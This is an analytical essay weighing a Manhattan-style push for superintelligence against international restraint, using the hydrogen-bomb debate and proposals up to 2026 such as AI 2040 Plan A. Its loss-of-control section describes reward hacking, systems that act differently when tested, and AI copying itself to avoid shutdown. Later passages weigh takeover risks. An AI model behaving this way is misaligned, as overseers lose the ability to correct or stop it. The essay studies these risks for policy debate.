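# National mobilisation or restraint: how to respond to a technology that could destroy humanity

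## The two responses and what separates them

In January 1950 US President Harry Truman had to decide whether to order a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, which his advisers expected to release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union had exploded its first atomic bomb the year before, and some of the people around Truman wanted the country to commit all the resources it could to building the new weapon first. Others wanted him to announce that the United States would not build it.

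Governments face a similar choice over superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes two opposed views. One is that the United States should lead an effort like the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, so that democracies develop superintelligence before their rivals. The other is that the technology is too dangerous to build in competition, and that states, including China, should agree on limits. Both sides speak of an existential threat, but one may mean a threat to a country's survival and the other a threat to humanity's. *The United States Military Position* (1949), by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was about the danger to the United States when it described a Soviet monopoly of the hydrogen bomb as "intolerable". A few weeks earlier, the physicists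 Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi had advised the government that the weapon's very existence was "a danger to humanity as a whole".

### What mobilisation consists of

In a national mobilisation, a state convinces its officials and public that there is an emergency and uses money, industry, talent and secrecy to get ahead of a rival. Nobody in the AI debate proposes going as far as "total mobilisation", a phrase from a 1930 essay by the German writer Ernst Jünger about states that turn a whole society to war, down to "the homeworker at her sewing machine" (quoted in *Ernst Jünger on Total Mobilisation in the Age of the Worker*, The Disorder of Things, 2013).

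The emergency comes first, because the rest depends on it. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, wrote to Truman in November 1949 to argue for an all-out effort, and he wanted the president to take the matter to the public and to the United Nations. He wrote that the people of New York were entitled to know that a harmless-looking merchant ship might bring a Soviet hydrogen bomb into their harbour. Such candour also had a practical purpose, because an all-out programme would need the support of scientists and, almost as much, of the nation, as David Lilienthal (1949) told Truman in *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, a memorandum from the Atomic Energy Commission, which he chaired. The nearest thing today is the White House website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, which opens with the statement that America is in a race for "Super Intelligence"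 and intends to win it.

McMahon put the cost of developing the bomb at $200 million to $300 million, less than a sixth of what the Manhattan Project had cost. He expected the work to require new reactors, bulk purchases of lithium and the presence of famous physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory. In AI, the American government's most visible effort is the Genesis Mission, which President Donald Trump launched in November 2025 to combine AI, supercomputers and the national laboratories for scientific research. Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026) reports federal commitments of more than $5 billion, a first round of 278 projects chosen from more than 5,000 applications, and an official comparison with the urgency and ambition of the Manhattan Project. The projects apply AI to fields such as nuclear energy, new materials and quantum computing. So far the mission resembles the Manhattan Project more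 in how it is presented than in its purpose, because it is a large research programme and not an attempt to build a superintelligence.

A mobilising state has to publicise the danger while hiding its work, and these aims conflict. The Joint Chiefs wanted every decision about the hydrogen bomb classified at the highest level and thought the country could keep the secret, but McMahon thought the reactors, the lithium and the votes in Congress would reveal the effort to Moscow. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, do not yet see AI subject to the level of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race.

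The last factor is a named rival. For McMahon it was the Soviet Union, "the sole potential enemy in sight"; for American advocates of an AI race it is China. But a government can name a rival that has not yet entered the race. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* presents Chinese developers as competing along other lines of progress, shaped by industry constraints and Beijing's priorities. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

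### Degrees of restraint

Restraint means choosing not to build a technology that one could build, or slowing its development. It ranges from one country's private decision to a ban backed by force, and proposals made during the hydrogen-bomb debate fell at several points in this range.

The form of restraint that needs the least institutional machinery, though perhaps the hardest politically, is for one actor to hold back whatever the others do. Six of the eight scientists who signed the report of the General Advisory Committee (1949), the panel that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, recommended this. They doubted that the Soviet Union would produce a hydrogen bomb within a decade, did not believe that an American programme would deter it from trying, and thought that the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough for reprisals. Fermi and Rabi, the other two, favoured mutual restraint.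 They wanted the president to declare that starting such a programme was wrong in principle, and to invite other countries to join the United States in pledging not to start one. They were willing to do without inspectors, because a Soviet programme would eventually need a test explosion, which the United States would very probably detect.

McMahon thought this was naive. The United States had insisted since 1946 that atomic weapons called for far-reaching international controls, and now some of its advisers would settle for "a mere paper pledge". His objection leads to the next degree, a treaty with verification, which lets the parties check that the others are keeping their word. An enforced ban goes further by subjecting violators to penalties or force. A moratorium, a halt to developing a specified technology for a set time or until conditions are met, can take any of the collective forms,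 since states may agree to it or have it imposed on them. Some writers on AI would go as far as an international monopoly on advanced research, an idea Rendall and colleagues trace to American plans from the 1940s for controlling atomic energy.

People also disagree about how to get from one degree to the next. Henry Smyth and Gordon Dean, two of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, both wanted new talks with Moscow but gave Truman opposite advice on whether to renounce the bomb first. Smyth wanted to renounce it as a gesture of good faith and then negotiate. He added that a decision not to build is easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Dean feared that renunciation would hand the Soviet Union a potential monopoly. He preferred to raise the prospect of the bomb with the Kremlin in secret, use it to press for controls, and build if the talks failed. The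 argument about AI includes the same disagreement over whether an unbuilt weapon is more useful in negotiations as a concession or as a threat.

### Effort and aim

Mobilisation and restraint can overlap. McMahon, who wanted the crash programme, also wanted the United States to offer to give up the bomb in return for an enforceable system of control. The General Advisory Committee, which opposed the programme, asked in the same report for more work on tactical atomic weapons and an urgent study of how to produce more fissile material. Each was taking a position both on how much effort the state should make and on whether that effort should go into getting ahead or reducing the danger.

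Mobilisation in the full sense means making a great effort to get ahead. McMahon's plan is the classic example. The closest AI equivalent is the 2024 recommendation by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, that the country fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire human-level AI. But a state can also try to get ahead without much effort. By McMahon's account, the Atomic Energy Commission had been working towards a hydrogen bomb since before the Soviet test, on a schedule that would have delivered it in about 1958, and no one in authority had objected. The Trump administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" is another example, because it leaves most of the effort to private companies.

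A country can just as well put its effort into reducing the danger. The research organisation RAND has proposed a "Freedom of Action" strategy in which the US government would spend now on safety research, tracking who holds how much computing power, technology to verify possible agreements, and emergency plans (summarised in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 473*). The strategy also seeks American advantage, but most real policies mix aims in this way. The Fermi–Rabi pledge also aimed to reduce the danger, but required little effort beyond a declaration. A current low-effort example is Trump's announcement on 20 November 2026, the day after he met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, that the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, notes that China's own record of the meeting adds little detail.

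A government can declare an emergency over AI and spend heavily without choosing to race, since it may put the money into safety or into inspecting its rivals. A government may also be racing while doing very little.

### Four terms

The argument over AI leans on four ideas that need some explanation.

Superintelligence is a step beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence might be as far ahead of humans as humans are of frogs or fieldmice. No such system exists. One might follow soon after AGI because AI systems help engineers build better AI systems, which are then more useful for building the next ones. If each round goes faster than the last, researchers call the result an intelligence explosion. Sceptics reply that good ideas still have to pass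 through procurement, production and everyday use, which takes time. Katzke and Futerman point out that gradual improvement would let other states keep pace, and that only a sudden leap could give its owner a decisive advantage, meaning a lead so large that even nuclear-armed rivals could no longer resist or deter that owner.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' wishes and that nobody can any longer correct or stop them. The worry starts with training, where developers reward behaviour that looks right. The reward is only a stand-in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Training also selects for what a system does and reveals little about why it does it, so a system with the wrong goal may behave perfectly until its circumstances change. Testing is of limited help because leading systems can often tell a test from real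 use and sometimes change their behaviour accordingly. Loss of control does not require malice. The physicist Stephen Hawking compared humanity's position to that of ants in a valley that an engineer is about to flood for a hydroelectric scheme. A system with almost any goal would also have a reason to avoid being switched off, for instance by copying itself to other machines.

How likely this is remains in dispute, and Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review that found extreme confidence hard to justify in either direction. But the possibility is a real difference from 1950, because a hydrogen bomb has no aims of its own. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence able to overpower a great power's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if control failed.

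Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that developers need to train and run advanced AI. It is scarce and physical, and a large share of the most advanced chips comes from Taiwan. A state that wants to get ahead can therefore buy large amounts of compute and deny it to others, as the United States has tried to do, not very consistently, with its controls on chip exports to China. States that want restraint can count and inspect compute, much as arms controllers counted missiles. Rendall and colleagues doubt that this will work forever, because they think better algorithms are likely to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

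The security dilemma is an older idea from the study of international relations. Steps that one state takes to be safer make others less safe, so they respond in kind, and both sides end up worse off. Suppose that the United States builds up a lead in AI only to avoid falling behind. Officials in Beijing cannot be sure of that motive, and they see a project that might one day locate China's missile submarines or shoot down its missiles, leaving it unable to retaliate after a nuclear attack. They may build a rival system or, in a crisis, consider striking first. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. Even if he is right, a state may act on a threat it has misjudged, and AI capabilities are much harder to count than aircraft.

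### The choice in December 2026

The question is pressing now because AI has begun to help build AI. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that AI coding agents play a crucial role in engineering new systems, which is arguably an early stage of the feedback loop. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, the combined estimate was a 50% chance that AI would be able to outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many now expect AGI within a decade, and a few researchers think it has already arrived. Control of AI has not kept up. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations from August 2026, including reports on a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. The ambition extends to China, where the company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs.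 In November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, but it did not call for a slowdown.

Advocates of mobilisation and of restraint can agree on most of this and still reach opposite conclusions. They disagree about whether nuclear mobilisation made anyone safer and whether nuclear restraint ever held. Even so, Gibbons (2026) contends in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray. They also disagree about whether a government can still choose to hold back after presenting a technology as a threat to national survival, which scholars call securitisation, and about whether rivalry forces states to race whatever they would prefer, or whether each would stop if it could trust the other to do so. The value of winning is just as uncertain. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard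 (2026) asks how a marginal lead in AI models turns into military domination and why the winner should expect to stay in control. Anyone who favours an agreement has to show that inspectors could check it and that Washington and Beijing would keep it.

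## The case for national mobilisation

The best-known argument for national mobilisation on superintelligence is *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. People in Silicon Valley had talked for years about a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to secure such a programme, credits the essay with taking the idea into the mainstream.

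Aschenbrenner's main claim is that within a few years the US government will be running the development of superintelligence, in what he calls "The Project". Although he describes this claim as "not normative, but descriptive", much of the essay explains why Americans should want it to happen soon.

### From automated research to "The Project"

The argument starts from trends in AI progress, which Aschenbrenner (2024) counts in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The compute used to train leading models was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, and better algorithms were adding as much again. Together, these multiply to a factor of about 10,000 over four years, before counting the gains from turning chatbots into agents that can carry out tasks. OpenAI had taken four years to get from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he compares to going from a preschooler to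 a smart high-school student. He argued that a second jump of that size by 2027 made AGI by then "strikingly plausible".

AI research is done at a computer, so a company with an AI system that could do the job could run many copies of it. In the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner estimates that the chips available in 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million researchers, compared with the few hundred a leading laboratory had. At half an order of magnitude (about threefold) a year, human researchers would need a decade to make algorithms 100,000 times more efficient. He thinks automated researchers could do it in a year or less.

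He estimates that a millionfold increase in research effort would make progress only ten times faster, because all those copies would share a limited supply of compute for their experiments. The best counterargument he had heard came from his friend James Bradbury, who argued that tens of thousands of academics already do machine-learning research but contribute little to progress at the leading laboratories, so extra researchers may matter less than he supposes. If the last tenth of a researcher's job proves hard to automate, he expects a delay of a couple of years.

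The next step in the argument concerns military power. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence with the technological lead of 20 to 30 years that the American-led coalition had over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would bring a similar advantage even against nuclear powers. Much of the argument depends on this claim, which Fearon, among others, disputes.

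None of this helps the United States if somebody steals the result. A finished AI model is a large file of numbers, called its weights, and whoever copies the file has the model. *Lock Down the Labs* describes American laboratories with almost no vetting of staff, secrets stored on easily hacked commercial services, and researchers who discussed their work at parties. Aschenbrenner thought Google DeepMind probably had the best security of any of them, yet it placed itself at level 0 on a scale where level 3 was needed to keep out North Korea and level 4 to have a chance against the most capable states. He also worried about the theft of unpublished algorithms. He thought stealing them could help China as much as having ten to a hundred times more compute, whereas American export controls had raised the cost of compute there perhaps threefold. His worst case was the theft of a model able to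 automate AI research just before an intelligence explosion, because the thief could then start one too.

He expected China to steal the algorithms. In 2024 he rated Chinese models as comparable at best to those of second-tier American laboratories, but in a decade China had built roughly as much new generating capacity as the United States had in total. He thought China could win by building faster and using the stolen algorithms. This frightened him because a dictator with superintelligence could staff the army and police with obedient machines, and so prevent the kind of coups and revolts that have ended past dictatorships. He admitted that he did not know what China's leaders intended. He also said he didn't know what the right values were and wanted to keep a world in which people could still correct their mistakes, so his case did not rest on American values being better.

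He concludes in *The Project* that the government will not "let a random SF startup develop superintelligence". Startups cannot keep out a determined intelligence service, and he does not want a chief executive to command what would at first be the most powerful weapon in the world. He expects the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site by 2027 or 2028. Allies would join under something like the Quebec Agreement, the secret pact under which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb. Other countries would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own projects, much as states without nuclear weapons do under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

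### How a lead is supposed to buy safety

So far this is an argument about a threat to the United States and its allies. It is stronger than an ordinary call to arms because Aschenbrenner also takes loss of control seriously, and offers the race as the answer to it. He writes that a lead of one to two years leaves a reasonable margin to get safety right, while a lead of one to two months leaves none. A country two years ahead could stop for six months during the intelligence explosion to check that its systems were under control and still be ahead, while a country two months ahead would fall behind. The country with the longer lead could also stay ahead while switching much of its compute from making models more capable to making them safe. He calls using the lead this way "cashing in" part of it.

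The tenfold speed-up explains why he thinks a short lead is so dangerous. During an intelligence explosion, two months would bring as much progress as 20 months at the ordinary rate, so a two-month lead might still be a large military advantage. But officials would have only those two months to decide whether an ambiguous test result was a sign of danger.

This gives people who fear extinction a reason to want the United States well ahead. The argument holds only if the country knows how large its lead is and is willing to give some of it up. Aschenbrenner imagines a case in which the safety measurements look unclear and a three-month delay seems wise, but then a report arrives that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He is "not confident" that a government project would handle this competently, but he is confident that competing startups would do worse.

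He says much less about a pause. In *Parting Thoughts* he credits the people he calls doomers with having seen AGI coming, but dismisses calls to "indefinitely pause AI" as naive about authoritarian states. He argues more fully against a safety treaty, which he calls "fanciful". Governments that believed in AGI enough to fear it, he argues, would also believe that a lag of a few months could become permanent, so the temptation to cheat would be enormous. He contrasts this with the arms control of the 1980s, which left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so that neither could gain much by secretly building more. An agreement not to build superintelligence would lack that protection against cheating.

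That is a serious objection to any agreement between close rivals. But it is hard to reconcile with his own ending, in which the United States waits until it is clearly going to win, then offers China shared benefits and a guarantee of non-interference if it accepts safety rules and runs no rival project. China would have to trust that guarantee just when the United States had least need to honour it. Futerman's *Against Aschenbrenner* criticises the essay for never properly considering a pause.

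### The forecasts two and a half years later

Aschenbrenner dated his predictions, so people can check them, and the technical ones have done well. He expected AI to outperform people with PhDs in raw problem-solving by 2025 or 2026, and it does. He expected agents to begin automating software engineering widely by 2027 or 2028, and they are already doing so, including when the software is a new AI system. Two months after his essay appeared, Kannegieter argued in *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) that the prediction of AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. That doubt was reasonable then and looks weaker now, although nobody has yet made a decade of algorithmic progress in a year.

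The security forecast is harder to judge. Aschenbrenner predicted that the laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026 at the latest. *America's Superintelligence Project* calls all of the leading American laboratories "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (by the Chinese Communist Party), but that is an assessment, and successful espionage rarely becomes public. There is better evidence that security remained loose. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts two accidental lapses at Anthropic in March 2026, when a misconfigured content system revealed an unreleased model early and the company exposed the source code of its programming tool. In a talk called *Security*, a co-leader of a task force of about 40 people said it aimed to give American laboratories the option of "security level 5" within three years, so even people working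 on the problem full-time did not regard it as solved.

He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and the Project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028. That period has only just begun. So far, the government's actions resemble the race he described much more than the Project.

### What Washington has mobilised

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI, with multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies and the highest defence priority rating for their supplies. These would have been real tools of mobilisation, but the commission can only advise Congress. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) supported American leadership but thought the Manhattan Project was a strategically mistaken model. They preferred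 the Apollo programme, which they saw as an effort by the whole of society rather than a narrow project like the one that built the atomic bomb.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", takes a different route to that end. GovCIO Media's *Trump AI Orders Call for Speed in Building Infrastructure* reported that the plan set out to dismantle regulatory barriers and build up domestic capabilities, and that an order signed the same day directed agencies to make it easier for companies to build large data centres. Fox News described the private sector's role as building and operating the infrastructure. The plan therefore mobilises land, permits and electricity for private firms, but does not merge the laboratories or put them under a public chain of command.

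The Genesis Mission of that November does use the state's own resources. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) names the Secretary of Energy as responsible for it. The executive order creating it places the country in a "decisive race", according to TRT World's *Trump signs executive order creating 'Genesis Mission' AI initiative*. But the goals CIO Dive lists are faster discovery, higher productivity, energy dominance and a better return on public research spending.

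Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, comes closest to addressing Aschenbrenner's worries about security. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to act on the secure deployment of frontier models. It also told officials to look for grant money for AI that finds software vulnerabilities and to expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists. The order brings the security agencies into contact with the laboratories but leaves the companies in charge of the laboratories.

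Then, on 29 September 2026, Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, which tells federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications and in documents other than statutes (Mills, *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"*, 2026). It gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to propose a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). The order followed a White House summit at which technology executives signed a separate accord (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). Trump later wrote that people who refused the new term would be "THE ENEMY!" (Blazakis, *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’*, Talking Points Memo, 2026). The order's instructions concern vocabulary.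 They attach the name of a hypothetical future technology to every chatbot the government uses, which if anything makes it harder for officials to discuss the technology Aschenbrenner was warning them about.

Two weeks before the order, Trump dismissed the fear of an existential crisis for humanity as a "hoax", according to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (2026). He was replying on his social network to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who had called for the leading AI companies to coordinate a slowdown, adopt safety standards and let independent experts audit their models. Trump accused Amodei of "pretending to be a perfect little angel". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart, (High IQ) President", and that restrictions on American companies would only help Chinese ones. China's Foreign Ministry also dismissed the fears that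 week, as "fear-mongering". By late November Trump was speaking of "joint guardrails" with Xi, so his position may be less fixed than his posts suggest.

In September, at least, he accepted Aschenbrenner's claims about China but rejected his claims about the technology. The argument that a lead would make America safer depends on both. A president who thinks loss of control is a hoax has no reason to use the lead for safety work, and will treat every month of it as a reason to keep going. It is also doubtful that safety rules would make America lose the race. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argued in November 2025 that their effect on the race is so small that "even the sign is uncertain", meaning that they might help.

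### Which measures follow from which reason

Aschenbrenner runs together several reasons for mobilising, and they call for different things.

If the aim is to beat a rival, the state needs power stations, data centres on American soil, a coalition that controls the chip supply chain, and export controls to keep the best chips from China. It can get most of this through private companies, as the Action Plan tries to do. The aim does not itself require secrecy or a government laboratory.

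Preventing theft calls for much more intrusive measures. Aschenbrenner wants data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases, researchers with security clearances working in sealed rooms, approval from several people before anyone runs code, and regular penetration tests by the NSA. He quotes a security expert's estimate that even after a crash effort by a private company, China could probably still steal the weights if it made the theft its first priority. That is why he thinks security "alone is sufficient to necessitate the government project". He also expects companies to underinvest in security until the government acts, because these measures slow research and a laboratory that accepts a 10% slowdown loses ground to its competitors, even though the country is better off with slightly slower progress than with progress that China copies at once. A country that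 did not want to race would also have reason to take many of these measures. It would want to keep stolen weights out of circulation, and Aschenbrenner calls security the first line of defence against a system that its developers cannot control.

The remaining reason is that the state may not notice the danger in time. Aschenbrenner cites the slow start of the atomic bomb project. After Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, Fermi received $6,000 for his research, and in 1941 an American committee ignored for months a British finding that a bomb was inevitable. The remedy is briefings, hearings, and a couple of years' preparation before the crisis. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article in a US Marine Corps University journal, recommends that the armed forces advise policymakers on both winning the AGI race and averting the existential risks that would remain for the winner.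 Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, has done some of the preparatory work by setting out four priorities and seven safety features for a project under direct government control. But a government that notices the danger still has to decide what to do, and Truman's advisers, who were all alert to the hydrogen bomb, gave him opposite advice.

### Does the state take over?

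Aschenbrenner reports that most of his friends in San Francisco find the Project obvious once they have considered it. The argument is that superintelligence will matter enormously to national security, so the government will run it. In July 2024, a critic on an online forum accepted his main premises but denied that government control follows from them.

The critic pointed out that electricity, steel, explosives and computing are indispensable to every modern army, yet no country needed a Manhattan Project to get them. Governments buy them, often without being the largest customer, and protect their military secrets by controlling only the last few steps of production. A foreign power with plenty of electricity still cannot build a B-2 bomber without the blueprints and the engineers. Nuclear weapons are the exception among military technologies, because the state oversees so much of the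 production chain. If advanced AI turns out to be a general input that armies combine with their own data and tools, the government can guard that data and those tools and leave the rest of the industry alone.

The strength of this reply depends on how much work it takes to turn a model into a weapon. Unlike a power grid, a model can be copied onto a disk and stolen. A thief who had a model that could automate AI research, and the chips to run it, would have most of what he needed to build a weapon, so the last few steps would protect very little. Other participants in the discussion also argued that training such a model requires an enormous, conspicuous cluster of chips, which a government could seize or control, much as governments could with uranium enrichment plants. The comparison with electricity looks weaker in 2026 than it did in 2024, because AI agents already help to build their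 successors.

The critic is right, however, that the inference skips a step, which is easy to miss because "Project" can refer to very different arrangements. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a retrospective on the essay, describes it as a call for the largest peacetime nationalisation in American history. But Aschenbrenner allows for arrangements as loose as the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture between the government, the laboratories and the cloud companies. If these count as a Project, the prediction is of heavy state involvement, which is very likely, and the June 2026 order may be an early sign of it. A single merged effort under government command is a much stronger prediction, and no American policy between 2024 and 2026 has moved far towards it. A government that wants influence can get it more easily in other ways, for instance by offering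 a company help with network security in return for a say in its decisions.

The government may also act too late. Officials could stay unconvinced until an AI system does something nobody can ignore, and by then several companies might have the methods and compute to build another. Aschenbrenner sees this danger too, and treats the timing of the government's entry as one of the few things still undecided. He wants it to enter early because a rushed takeover in the middle of an intelligence explosion would come after the secrets had already leaked.

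## The case for restraint and international agreement

Aschenbrenner's plan works only if the winner of the race can control what it has built. Advocates of restraint doubt that anyone could. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) writes in *Keep the Future Human* that if the race goes on much longer, "there is an inevitable winner: AI itself". Advocates of restraint see the technology as a greater threat than the rival country, and argue that a country gains nothing by being first to build something nobody can control.

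Aguirre starts from the fact that nobody can tell from a model's weights how it will go about a task. He argues that people could not keep control of such a system once it was much faster and more capable than they are, so a state that built one to gain power would instead lose power to it. Solving alignment, which means getting AI to reliably do what people want, would remove only part of the danger. A few companies could still take over most economic activity, and other great powers would try to stop an adversary from gaining a decisive advantage.

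The AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, became known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which the race ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Its sequel, *AI 2040*, rejects Aschenbrenner's hope that the winner would "cash in" a lead to make AI safe. The project expects the lead to be small and doubts that the winner would slow down alone. If a company did keep control of its systems, a handful of people, or even one person, would command the world's only superintelligences for some months. The project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, says in a July 2026 interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that a president cannot easily use a nuclear arsenal to become a dictator at home, but that superintelligence would be as useful against domestic opponents as against foreign ones.

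In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) accept for the sake of argument that AGI would bring a decisive advantage, but still conclude that racing is in no state's interest. They describe five ways in which AI could kill 100 million people or do comparable harm: AI systems with the wrong goals might take over, a ruler might misuse obedient ones, a rival might start a preventive war, a series of disruptions might cause society to break down, or competition might lead people to hand power to AI bit by bit. These rest on different assumptions, so a reader who dismisses one still has reason to worry about the rest. But only a takeover by AI makes victory worthless to the winner. If control turned out to be easy, the winner could gain a great deal, and the case for restraint would depend on the dangers of misuse, war and upheaval.

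### Four proposals

Aguirre would stop developers from building systems that combine high autonomy, broad competence and intelligence at or above the level of the best humans. He would allow "Tool AI", which can be very capable as long as it lacks that combination. Governments would cap the compute used to train and run AI, make developers strictly liable for harm done by systems with all three properties, and require stronger proof of safety for more capable systems. A country could begin with oversight and liability at home, but Aguirre thinks lasting containment would need international agreements. He sets no end date for these limits. He would let humanity as a whole choose to build something more powerful, but only once people know how to do so safely and can govern the result.

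The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Aguirre co-founded, organised the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. Its single sentence calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". It does not specify which countries must agree or how long the prohibition should last. More than 71,000 people have signed. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon among them. The statement's brevity probably made it easier for people with so little in common to sign.

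Both conditions are hard to meet. Experts' estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity range from about zero to near certainty, so a scientific consensus could take decades. The Statement also does not specify who would decide that scientists had reached one. The second condition lets the public block even a system that scientists consider safe.

In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, published in *Time* in September, Miotti (2026) argues that governments should act at once and not wait for "another warning shot", meaning an incident that reveals the danger without ending in catastrophe. A draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute outlines what a prohibition might look like as a treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research,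 while people could keep using today's safe applications. The halt would last until development could proceed without risking extinction, geopolitical instability or misuse.

The fourth proposal, "AI 2040: Plan A", is a 90-page scenario that the AI Futures Project published on 9 July 2026. The project calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of". In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, about a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive, and most other countries join within months. At first they stop all new training but keep running existing models. Research resumes in 2030, nearly all of it public, so dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. Capabilities then rise under a shared limit until 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field. Development pauses again while researchers use those systems to help solve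 alignment, which takes until 2040. Kokotajlo says the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved.

The proposals set different limits on AI. By 2035, Plan A would allow autonomous, general AI at the level of top experts, which Aguirre wants to prevent. The Statement and Miotti set the limit at superintelligence, but don't specify how close to it a developer may come. Miotti also wants governments to act before the next crisis, whereas in Plan A they act during one. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, defends preparing for a crisis in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), citing the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis and favours whoever has a plan ready.

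### Restraint as a national effort

Plan A is a slowdown, but it would need a state effort on the scale of a mobilisation. The governments would have to track and inspect the world's AI chips, move them into licensed data centres, and build new data centres in other countries. They would confine the fastest AI-driven growth to monitored zones, and pay citizens a dividend as AI took most of their jobs. They would also have to subsidise safety research, because a company that must publish everything has little reason to pay for discoveries that its competitors can use.

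Eli Lifland, one of the authors, estimates in a supplement called "Comparing Possible Plans" how much safety work this would buy. As Hamamoto (2026) reports in *What Is AI 2040?*, he expects a million researcher-years of safety work under Plan A and 200 in an all-out race, with 200,000 times as much compute behind it. The supplement compares Plan A with four other courses the United States might take from early 2029:

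| Plan | What happens | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China agree on a verified slowdown and open research | about 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages China's programme and spends its lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
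| C+ | The US slows its own companies through regulation | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race at close to full speed | 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Plan B is much like Aschenbrenner's Project. It merges the main American laboratories into one effort under the president, but adds sabotage. Lifland gives it twice Plan D's chance of avoiding a takeover, so by his estimates a mobilisation that actually used its lead to improve safety would be much better than an unrestrained race. The authors still rank it well below Plan A because of the risk of war, and they fear that a government would carry out the sabotage and skip the slowdown.

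The figures are judgements, and Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in their precise values. Under looser assumptions, the authors' own estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover in Plan D ranged from 10% (Kokotajlo) to 55% (Ryan Greenblatt). Their estimates for Plan A were much closer, at 70% to 81%. All five who gave odds thought Plan D was the most likely course.

They also considered Plan S, a complete shutdown that would halt frontier development indefinitely. They are sympathetic to it and think it might be better than Plan A. Its rules are simpler, so well-meaning officials would be less likely to get them wrong. But they expect that even a well-run shutdown would plausibly collapse into another race within about a decade.

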